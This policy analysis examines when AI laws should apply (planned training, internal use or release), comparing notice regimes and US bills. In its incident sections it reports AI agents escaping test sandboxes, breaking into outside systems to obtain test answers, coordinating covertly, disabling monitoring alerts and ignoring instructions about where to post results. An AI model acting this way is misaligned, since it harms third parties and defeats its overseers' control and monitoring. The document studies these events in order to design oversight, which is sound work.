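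Fewer than a third of the roughly 21,000 large livestock operations the EPA counts now have federal permits. Some of the others never discharge and some have state permits, so this figure does not measure unlawful pollution. But it suggests how much narrower a scheme can become when it covers only those who have already done the act or admit they will.

### Why the words of the statute decided the farm cases

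Congress had not regulated planned discharges, but neither court held that the Constitution prevents it from doing so. California's legislature had regulated them, in a water law that requires a report from anyone "discharging waste, or proposing to discharge waste" where it could affect the state's waters. The merger and chemical statutes also expressly require notice before the act, so the livestock cases would not support an argument that a chemical company has no obligations until its factory is running.

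The rulings also concerned permits, and an agency's power to collect information is often wider than its power to require a permit. The Clean Water Act separately lets the EPA demand information from the owners of point sources. In 2011 the agency proposed using this power to collect basic facts about livestock farms, but it withdrew the proposal the following year. BIS also relied on a power to collect information, so the farm cases would not have decided whether the BIS rule was lawful.

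They matter more for AI bills whose wording covers only the completed act. If Congress gave an agency power over developers that "deploy" a frontier model, a rule covering developers with the potential to deploy one would probably fail for the same reason as the 2003 farm rule. The FRONTIER Act, which omits California's words "intends to use", carries a similar risk. Officials could try to fill the gap by regulation, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a regulatory definition generally cannot override a statutory one. Courts are also less willing to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law since the end of *Chevron* deference, under which they accepted any reasonable reading.

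### Drafting devices for AI laws

The table compares what each law accepts as a plan and how it handles a change.

| Law | Event that counts as a plan | Main evidence | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, agreed deals | Signed agreement or letter of intent | Affidavit of good faith | Notification expires after a year, or when the parties announce the end of the deal during review |
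| Toxic Substances Control Act | Intention to manufacture commercially | Signed statement, research history, site and process | Company updates the notice, then reports the start of manufacture |
| Modified Code 3.1 | Decision to build or authorise a plant | Government's declaration, checked against construction | Government sends further design information |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 2 | Expected activity above a set quantity | Government's forecast, checked by reports and inspections | Five days' notice of additional activity |
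| Clean Water Act, large livestock farms since 2011 | None, because only a discharge counts | Evidence of the discharge | Not applicable |

An AI statute could define a plan as the approval of a training run by someone with authority to spend the money, and require a short file like the one the EPA uses for chemicals. The file might contain the signed approval, the reservation of chips, the data centre's address, the expected number of parameters and training tokens, the results of smaller trial runs and the intended start date. Companies already keep this information for business reasons. A company's approval of its own training run is weaker evidence than a letter of intent, which is also signed by a second party that would notice a false date. A contract with a cloud provider partly solves this problem because the provider signs it too, but it may not show which model the company plans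 to train, since the same chips can train several.

The merger rules on quantities would help developers whose planned compute is near a threshold. A developer could state the compute it firmly intends to use and the most it might use, for example 9 x 10^25 and 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP. The law could then base the notice on the higher figure, so a developer could not avoid reporting by giving a low forecast. A plan to use "up to" 10^26 FLOP would not be enough, because that description also fits a company that trains nothing.

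In the invented training run from the first section, the developer approves its plan on 10 January and starts training on 1 March. A 30-day wait, as in the merger rules, would end on 9 February and would not delay training. The 90-day wait in the chemical rules would end on 10 April, 40 days after the intended start, and an extended review could take far longer. If the developer only had to report the start, as chemical companies do in their second notice, it would have until 31 March and could keep training in the meantime.

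The decision on 10 May to add reinforcement learning from 1 June would be harder to accommodate. A new 90-day wait would postpone that stage to 8 August, and even a 30-day wait would delay it by eight days. The Chemical Weapons Convention's five-day rule would require notice by 27 May, 24 days before the total crosses 10^26 FLOP, and would not interrupt the work. Short notice without a wait seems better for enlarged plans.

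To keep the register of planned runs up to date, a notice could lapse a year after filing unless the developer had reported that training had begun. A developer that later revived the project would file again. Companies would not need to report every plan they abandoned, and officials would not have to assume that a run was still planned because they had heard nothing.

The comparison with mergers and chemicals is weakest on enforcement. Outsiders can usually find evidence of a merger or a chemical's sale, because a merged company has new owners and a commercial chemical has customers. A finished training run, however, may leave no outward sign for months. A developer that skipped the first notice could also skip the second, and the penalty for a missing notice would deter it only if someone could later obtain the approval, the chip contract and the training logs. An AI law that adopted paired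 notices would therefore also need to require developers to keep those records for several years, including for models they never released.

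## How much risk arises before a system is released

A release trigger applies too late if a model can do serious harm while only its developer has access to it. Someone could steal the model's parameters, usually called weights. The model could take unauthorised actions during training, testing or internal use. The developer could also use it to build more dangerous models faster. AI companies disclosed a good deal about unauthorised actions in 2026, but there is much less public evidence on theft and on faster research.

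### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The tests ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions from affecting the outside world. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents (models working through long tasks on their own) got onto the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for answers to the test.

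The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its products or its own customers' data.

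A research model that OpenAI had never intended to release publicly was the main cause of the incident, so a release trigger would never have applied to it. The Next Web makes the same point about the AI Act, whose duty to report serious incidents applies once a provider has placed a model on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part but was already public, so that duty might still have applied to what its agents did.

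A rule triggered by first internal use would probably not have covered the research model either, because a rule like SB 1047's would exempt reasonable evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly distinguishes research, which includes testing, from internal deployment, in which employees use a model for practical work. The worst publicly known accident with an unreleased model therefore happened at a stage that an internal-use rule would not normally cover.

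A rule based on planned training could have applied before the agents first entered an outside company's system on 9 July. OpenAI began the relevant training runs in May and June. If the BIS proposal had been in force, the planned compute had exceeded 10^26 operations, and OpenAI had settled its plans by the filing date of 15 April, BIS would have learned of the runs 85 days before the agents entered that system.

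It is much less certain that the notice would have prevented anything. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents gaining forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that agents had been using an improvised message board to share discoveries. If OpenAI had sent California a summary of internal risk on 30 June, it could have unintentionally left out the most important fact.

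### Two pauses in training

OpenAI stopped or delayed several training runs after July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point, so a register of planned runs would have needed an update that month.

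The July incident was only one reason for the pause. Preliminary evidence also suggested that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI determined this on 7 August, before releasing the model. Under a law that applied only after release, the government would have learned of this from a blog post or not at all.

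In a smaller incident on 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains frontier models with no live internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

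This model was still in training, so only a rule triggered by the planned or actual start of training, or one covering the developer, would have applied beforehand. The pause is ambiguous evidence because it shows both that OpenAI took the event seriously enough to stop its most valuable work for 11 days and that a company can react quickly without a legal duty.

OpenAI had already accepted in principle that some risks arise before release. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches a Critical threshold, "irrespective of deployment plans". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. If made law, this would be a condition on training, much closer to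 SB 1047 than to SB 53. Britain's AI Security Institute takes a similar view of the timing, though it does not want to mandate requirements. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

### Failures during internal use

Some failures occurred after employees began using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it was told to post its results only to an internal channel but published them on a public website. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and restored limited access.

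OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. That weakens the argument for relying on a report at release, because some of its contents may come from mistakes made during months of internal use. It also weakens the argument for a single assessment before internal use begins, which would have relied on the same inadequate tests. Regular reports would have been more useful here than either.

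According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company also reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A trigger at first internal use would have covered these agents.

Other developers have had similar problems, although OpenAI has published by far the most detailed account. Anthropic reviewed its tests after the July incident and found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from badly configured test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* also mentions disclosures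 by Google.

### Theft of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. A thief need not wait for release, or even for the end of training, because a copy saved partway through may already be useful. If the developer plans to publish the weights, theft matters only before release. If customers will use the model over the internet, the weights stay on the developer's servers and remain worth stealing after release.

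The public evidence here is mostly indirect. The Next Web reports that during the July incident, agents read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, such as passwords and access keys, and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI's chronology lists stolen credentials and data but no copied weights. The company still quarantined the research model's weights and tightened access to weights generally. An intruder with the same access but a different aim might have looked for the weights.

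American security agencies also take the possibility seriously. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two other agencies published voluntary practices for training and testing advanced agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies tell operators to pay particular attention to channels that someone could use to copy a model's weights. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the agencies' term for the most advanced AI.) The warning suggests that such copying is plausible, but it is little evidence of how often it has happened.

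A government would need to be told about training when it is planned, or at the latest when it starts, to check a developer's defences against theft before there is much to steal.

### Faster AI research

A developer can also use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help design its successor. This doesn't directly harm outsiders, but capabilities could advance faster than the company's safeguards or a government's ability to respond, while the public sees only older models.

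In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that there is empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They find it less clear how much such automation would accelerate AI capabilities or whether it would pose severe risks. They still favour some preparation, including giving the government more insight into how far companies have automated their research. Their position seems reasonable, because a model can write most of a company's code without doubling the pace of progress if the company is waiting for chips, experimental results or human decisions.

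OpenAI itself has expressed more concern. In August it cited "rapid progress in our internal research" as one reason for strengthening its safeguards. In September it quoted its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for "extreme caution" because of the rapid rise of machine intelligence, including the possibility of AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. These are informed opinions, but they do not measure how much faster the research became.

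A release trigger works worst on this route because the company never has to sell the model. A trigger at first internal use works well, as long as the law does not count research on the next model as part of testing the current one.

### How long models stay inside the company

Companies rarely publish when staff first use a model, so there is little data on how long models are used internally before release. Pistillo noted that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. The long-running model was still in limited internal use on 20 July 2026, about two months after OpenAI announced that it had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The research model behind the July incident had no planned release.

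These cases do not give a reliable average, since people tend to discuss intervals that are unusually long or models that caused trouble. The interval may be growing. OpenAI says that its new safety requirements slow releases, and a model held back for further work can remain available to the company's staff. Better safety practice could therefore lengthen the period before release, which rules triggered by release do not cover.

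How much more capable an unreleased model is than public ones depends partly on how many months ahead it is. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. If those trends applied to a single company, a model two months ahead of the public would be about 22% more capable at software development and 32% more capable at cybersecurity. With a six-month lead, the figures would be about 81% and 130%. These figures are rough, because capabilities rise in jumps as new models arrive and a company may build a model for a narrow purpose.

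The one direct comparison from the July incident is less clear. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), OpenAI originally described the research model as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, its latest public model. In August it described the two as comparable in scale. A regulator that looked only at size might have expected the research model to pose no more risk than the public one.

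Measuring the interval from first internal use also understates the period of risk. In the July case, the agents sent their first unauthorised message on 12 May, during a training run, before the evaluations that led to the break-in.

### Which triggers would have applied in time

The table shows whether each trigger would have required a notice before the event. It assumes that the models exceeded the law's compute threshold, that each trigger carries a duty to notify the government, and that an internal-use trigger exempts training and testing.

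| Event or risk | Planned training | Start of training | First internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, research model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Internet access on 20 September | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Long-running model's failures at work | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agents that suppressed alerts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if already public |
| Anthropic's three cases | Yes | Yes | Only if staff already used the models for work | Only if already public |
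| Theft of weights during training | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unreleased model used to speed up research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A rule covering the developer would have applied in every row, because OpenAI and Anthropic were large companies well before these events. The two training triggers would have applied in the same rows as each other and differ only in how much warning they provide. But existing law does less than the table suggests, because SB 53 doesn't require notice that training has begun.

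### Reasons to think the risk is modest

The documented harm to outsiders is small so far, mainly intrusions, stolen credentials and copied data. Asianet Newsable also reports that agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. This harm is far smaller than the catastrophes in SB 53, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the Hugging Face incident remained the most severe case OpenAI had found.

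The large incident totals in the news also need careful interpretation. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Some came from deliberate red-teaming. A developer may run a model hundreds of thousands of times, and if 4% of 500,000 runs went wrong in some way, that alone would produce 20,000 incidents. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of one test, but the test was designed so that the model could finish the task only by escaping.

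Developers have also disclosed a lot without waiting for a new law. OpenAI announced its part in the July incident two days after its monitoring flagged the incident, published a technical report, and let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. In September it disclosed six more incidents and started a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents.

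General law also applies before release. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit concerns the company's conduct while "developing and testing" its models, a phrase from Bonta's office quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations. The suit shows that a company can be sued over a model it never released, but only after something has gone wrong.

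SB 53's duties to report incidents and internal risk already cover unreleased models, which is probably the best argument against adding an earlier trigger. But those duties are narrower than they sound. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI could have argued that the July incident fell into none of these categories.

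The harms so far have been small, but that is weaker evidence about the next few years than about the past. In the July incident, the agents were trying to get test answers, and they gained control of systems that someone with worse aims could have damaged. The models are also improving quickly. We can't infer that the controls worked just because nobody was injured, though the events of 2026 don't prove that a catastrophe is near.

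### Limits of self-reported incidents

Most of these facts come from the companies whose conduct is in question. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked its own agents to it. When an incident affects another company, either that company or the developer can disclose it, but only the developer can disclose an incident that stays internal. The public record therefore probably overrepresents accidents with outside victims and underrepresents misuse of a model for research, tampering with internal systems and near misses.

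The published numbers also measure different things. According to California's complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks, and it can't sensibly be compared with the 100 organisations OpenAI informed or the tens of thousands of incidents under investigation. None of the three figures gives a rate without the number of runs and a common definition.

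The October practices provide a common definition, though companies do not have to use it. They define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. If developers reported both, along with the number of runs, a regulator could at least see whether the rate per run was rising.

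Differences between companies are also hard to interpret because a company that searches less will find less. OpenAI has been searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for unauthorised activity. A long list of incidents may therefore reflect a more thorough search as much as a less safe laboratory. Similarly, the jump in disclosures after July could mean that models became harder to control, that companies started looking, or both.

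Incidents that nobody detects go unreported. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

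Outside assessors can fill part of the gap. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can examine some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers will sometimes know that evidence is missing but not what it was.

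## What governments can do with advance notice

Officials who hear about a powerful model before its release can prepare for it, test it or try to stop it. They need no power over the developer to prepare, since a government can hire testers and repair its own computer systems at any time. Testing requires the developer's consent or a law that compels access, and stopping a model requires a law that states when officials may intervene. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order provides for preparation and voluntary testing. The main proposals for stopping a model would allow it only when danger is imminent, and a notice of planned training or release does not establish that.

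### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for testing a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

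The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval, so developers can ignore the framework without breaking any rule.

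The main purpose is to repair software before attackers can exploit it. The order sets up a clearinghouse through which officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find flaws and distribute fixes. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A month's head start helps, though a small hospital may take much longer to install a fix than a model takes to find the flaw.

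Unlike a compute threshold, a capability test can cover a small model that is very good at hacking. But the NSA needs a working model to test, so it cannot classify one that exists only as a plan. It could test a copy saved during training, though the result might change after more reinforcement learning. The order also sets no deadline for the NSA's answer. If the NSA took three weeks to classify a finished model and the developer then gave 30 days' access, 51 days would pass before partners could use it.

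### How the 30 days depend on the release date

The access period ends when the developer plans to release the model to partners, and the developer can change that date. In the hypothetical run from the first section, partners get access on 1 September, so the government could start testing on 2 August, after the developer's staff have used the model for eight days. The table shows what happens if the developer reconsiders its plans on 10 August.

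| Decision on 10 August | Date partners get access | Government access before that date |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the date | 1 September | 30 days |
| Release early | 15 August | 13 days |
| Postpone for more training | 1 October | 30 days, ending a month before release, unless the developer agrees to more |
| Cancel the release | None | Up to 30 days, with no release afterwards |

Postponement causes the most trouble. A developer usually postpones a release to change the model, so the version partners receive in October may differ from the one officials tested in August. The order does not specify whether a new version starts a new period. Cancellation wastes some of the testers' time, but they still learn what the developer can build.

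The 30-day period is also counted back from the model's release to "other trusted partners," a stage before public release that a developer might skip. Officials would then presumably count from the public release. If a developer keeps a model for its own research, it has no planned release, so the period never begins.

A better rule would start the review period on the day officials receive a testable model, much as the waiting period in merger law starts with a filing. It could set a minimum number of days and add a shorter period if the developer substantially changes the model. Officials would then have the same amount of time even if the launch date changed.

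### The framework since August

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework but would not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and its threshold but not the framework, and observers had expected to see the details. The next day, White House staff went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

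This secrecy could reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes an industry worry that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer because they know too little about the reviews. A start-up cannot plan for a test without knowing that its model is likely to be covered. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU's public criteria, which let a developer compare its planned compute with a published figure.

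The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could deliberately train a model to score well or badly. But it could publish how long a review takes, what officials may do with the model and how a company can contest a decision without revealing the questions. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether the reviews have found serious flaws or changed any release date.

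### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. To do so, the Secretary must find that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A narrow order could, for instance, let staff keep using a model for programming but bar its use in biology until the developer adds a safeguard.

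The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides in writing that the danger leaves no time. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To replace it with a final order, the Secretary must make a full written finding that states its factual basis. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts.

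Suppose government testers discover on 20 August that the model in the invented run can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the Secretary serves a provisional order that day. The developer has until 30 August to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order. If the developer asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 29 September. The provisional order lapses on 4 October, five days after that deadline, so the Secretary must issue any final order within those five days if there is to be no gap. A final order issued on 3 October would lapse on 1 January, four months after the planned partner release.

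These deadlines protect the developer quite well against a slow department. If the Secretary has not decided on the hearing by 4 October, the provisional order lapses and the Secretary can no longer issue a final order. The Secretary also can't issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

The developer has much less protection in court. Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it, so a mistaken order could keep a model off the market for weeks. The federal district court in Washington can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful, but suing does not suspend the order. The penalty for disobedience is up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violates an order could face up to ten years in prison.

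The requirement for technical evidence also has a gap. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a full finding, but only if the Secretary has already published methods for such assessments. Without published methods, the Secretary can make a full finding with no technical assessment.

The bill would require the Secretary to send each emergency order to congressional committees within three days and publish final orders, with redactions where needed. The publication rule does not mention new provisional orders, so customers might wait six weeks to learn why a launch had stopped.

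### An imminent release and an imminent harm

How soon a developer plans to release a model, if at all, does not determine how close a catastrophe is. The table gives four invented cases.

| Case | Is a release imminent? | Is a catastrophe imminent? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary model goes on sale tomorrow | Yes | No |
| A developer will publish the weights of a model tomorrow, and the model could help someone make a pathogen within a year | Yes | No, but nobody can recall the weights |
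| Agents inside a company are taking control of a power grid | No | Yes |
| A developer plans to start a very large training run in six months | No | No |

The period in Executive Order 14409 applies only when a release is imminent. It could cover the model going on sale or the published weights, if the NSA had designated them, but not the agents attacking the grid. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power clearly covers the attack on the grid, but not the sale of an ordinary model.

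Published weights are the hardest case, because an order against the developer can prevent the harm only if it comes before release. If "imminent" means that people are about to die, the Secretary must wait until someone is close to having a pathogen, and by then the order would be too late.

The bill's wording probably allows the Secretary to act on that day. The bill defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a disaster, so for the risk to be imminent, the risk itself must be present or impending, but the disaster need not be. Publishing the weights tomorrow would create such a risk tomorrow. The rule on notice supports this reading, because it implies that some imminent risks leave time to warn the developer and let it fix the problem.

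On that reading, though, "imminent" adds little, because almost any catastrophic risk that exists today is "present", including one that might take ten years to cause harm. A developer would argue that Congress chose "imminent" to limit a drastic power to real emergencies, and a court might read the definition more narrowly to fit the word's ordinary meaning. The drafters could avoid this dispute by letting the Secretary act when delay would make a catastrophe impossible, or much harder, to prevent. This would cover the irreversible release but not a distant danger that officials could still address next month.

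A plan to start training gives the Secretary much less evidence. Nobody can test the model six months before the run, so a finding would have to rely on forecasts of its capabilities. The bill also may not cover an unfinished model. Officials could use a registered plan to decide where to look, but it could seldom justify an emergency order.

### The bill's prospects

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package of AI bills could reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Democrat Frank Pallone to take over in January as chairman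 of the committee that holds the bill.

Trahan has since been rewriting it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published a new summary on 19 November, under which stricter state laws would survive, but had not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead alone. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced. The sponsors may therefore still change the July text of the emergency power.

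In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a separate bill on catastrophic risks, according to Semafor, but its text was not public.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the role of a judge

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would need an order from the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, according to a Politico report that CNA carried in October. A suspension would require a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

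That list is shorter than the one in the company's own June framework, in which Quartz (2026) counted four categories. The fourth was AI-accelerated AI development. Such research may cause no identifiable harm on any particular day, so it fits badly with a test of imminence. The FRONTIER Act does not list it as a separate ground either, though it does list chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits on its own.

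Requiring a judge's approval gives the developer an independent hearing before it loses the use of its model, but it also delays action. The delay need not be long, since judges in other fields can grant temporary orders within hours, though a judge may find it hard to assess secret test results that quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and the developer can bring an ordinary court challenge afterward. The choice depends largely on whether it seems worse to leave a dangerous model available for a few more days or to let a department stop a safe one without good evidence.

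Both proposals use outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent risk. In Anthropic's version, the 72 hours start when the evaluators complete their assessment. The time before that could matter more, since an assessment might take weeks and neither proposal sets a date by which evaluators must recognise a danger. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

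### The export-control suspension of June 2026

The government has already shown that it can stop a model without either bill. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department barred it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States. According to DW, it also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales.

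EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone worldwide, although the rule was about foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in the use of export controls.

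Commerce withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, and according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, customers regained access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post on X in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. Diversion means that a controlled product reaches someone who should not have it. The restrictions therefore rested legally on who might obtain the models, and the government did not have to show an imminent catastrophe.

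Both bills contain a clause meant to limit other routes of this kind. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But if Commerce again cited diversion instead, it could argue that the clause did not apply, and Anthropic would have to prove that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason. According to Politico, Anthropic's draft bars every department except Commerce from suspending a model, but that might not stop Commerce from using its own export controls.

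The suspension lasted 18 days, less than the 30 days the FRONTIER Act allows for deciding a hearing, so a formal procedure might not have ended any sooner than the negotiation did. However, it would have given the company a written reason and a list of conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

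The episode also supports early review. Officials who raise a concern before launch can settle it before anyone depends on the model. A suspension three days after launch interrupts customers who have already started to build on the model.

### Delay, leaks and informal pressure

Early notice need not delay anything if officials only receive information. Giving them access to the model takes longer, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. In the invented run, the 30 days would cause no delay, because partners get access 43 days after training ends. An earlier draft of the order specified 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Under that draft, the developer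 would have had to hand over the model on 3 June, two days into reinforcement learning, to keep the September date. If it waited for the finished model, partners would get access on 18 October, 47 days late.

A notice also contains information useful to competitors, such as the size of a run and its likely launch date. The usual solution is to keep notices confidential. The executive order makes government access subject to confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms, and the FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests. Such rules keep the information from journalists and from rival companies that use lawful means. They do less to stop an official from sharing it after taking a job with a competitor, so a good rule would also restrict who can read the notices and what those people may do afterward.

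Foreign intelligence services may try to steal the information that developers submit. A single office that holds the plans of every leading developer is an attractive target, and much more so if it also has access to unreleased models. The order therefore requires protection against cyberattacks and insiders. Governments can reduce the risk further by collecting less. A compute estimate, a start date and a contact name would be enough to schedule a review, and a spy would learn far less from them than from a description of the training method. Officials could then test the model on the developer's own servers to avoid creating a second copy of its weights.

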